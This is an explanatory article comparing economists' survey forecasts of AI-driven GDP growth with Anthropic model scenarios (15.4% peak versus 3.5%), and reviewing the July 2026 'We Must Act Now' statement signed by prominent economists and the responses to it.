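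Members of the public in Karger's survey forecast growth directly, with a median of 2.4% for 2025–29. Spread over the same five years, the Anthropic figure of 8.6% implies average growth of about 3.7%. The surveys used different samples and were more than five months apart, but people still seem to expect less growth than a standard model implies, given their own views about AI. Either they have noticed obstacles the model leaves out, or they haven't worked through what their views imply.

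### Why is one figure 3.5% and the other 15%?

Economists' median forecast for growth with very powerful AI is 3.5% in an average year in the late 2040s. Anthropic's 15.4% figure is the peak, reached in the twelve months before January 2030, of a scenario that nobody has said is likely. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic expects faster growth than economists do.

The survey and the model both cover 2025 to 2029, so comparing them over those years is fairer. In the extreme scenario, growth starts at about 2% and rises sharply only near the end, averaging about 8% over the five years. The economists forecast 3.3% for the same period, assuming rapid progress.

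Adoption could explain most of what remains. Suppose AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only 20% of the work it can affect, as in the modest scenario. The model's equations then give a GDP roughly 10% to 12% above the path without AI, instead of 32%.

| Growth per year | |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenario, last twelve months | 15.4% |
| Extreme scenario, average for 2025–29 | about 8% |
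| The same average, with adoption of 20% instead of 60% | about 4% |
| Economists' forecast for 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% |

The economists may well have assumed adoption this low, since they expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030. The two measures cannot be matched exactly, though, because an hour of AI-assisted work differs from a task that AI performs.

Substitution between tasks explains much less than the earlier arguments about weak links might suggest. The model already treats tasks as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. If displaced workers could change occupation without delay, the extreme scenario's gain would be about 44%, and lowering the elasticity to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, would reduce it only to about 42%. The published gain is 32% because many workers can't move that quickly. Weak links matter most when AI makes a task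 almost free, but here AI only about doubles productivity on the tasks it does. The survey didn't ask about substitution, so we don't know what elasticity the economists would have chosen.

The economists were imagining more capable AI than Korinek and colleagues were, but still predicted less growth. The survey's rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, whereas the Anthropic model leaves out robotics.

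The survey also gave AI until the end of 2030 to reach the rapid level, so growth in 2025–29 mostly comes before the full jump. The forecast for 2045–49 avoids this problem, but the Anthropic scenarios have nothing comparable. By then the largest gains might be over, or robots might have started a second boom.

The extreme scenario has growth averaging 8% over 2025–29. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist's 90th percentile is only 5.5%, so the typical economist would give that scenario less than a one-in-ten chance. Korinek and colleagues have offered no probability, so nobody can compare the two views on likelihood either. For the rest of this decade, the economists' doubts seem reasonable, because the extreme scenario requires the share of work done with AI to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Their forecasts for the 2040s are much harder to defend, since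 slow adoption is a weak reason to expect ordinary growth two decades after the technology arrives.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, economists from both ends of this range signed the same statement, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the first signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports almost 2,000 signatories within days.

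The signatories included Acemoglu, Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also lists senior people from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reports that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed too.

The 88-word statement warns that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI now, and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer it towards complementing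 people.

The statement contains no growth rate, probability or policy. People who put the chance of such a transformation at 5% and people who put it at 90% can both agree that it "could" happen. An economist could forecast 2.5% growth in Karger's survey and sign the statement without contradicting herself. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many prominent economists take the possibility seriously, but not that economists expect an economic takeoff.

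The signatories also had different reasons for wanting action. Acemoglu has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*), and his low projections puzzled Brynjolfsson. But Acemoglu thinks the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so he wants to redirect AI even if it adds little to growth. Korinek worries about speed. He said societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog and wanted a joint effort to see more clearly.

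John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the statement tells policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His criticism applies much more to the statement's demand for guardrails than to its demand for research, and the statement doesn't say which should come first.

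Agreement would probably have been harder to reach if the organisers had named any policies. In Karger's survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 37% supported a universal basic income. Only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.
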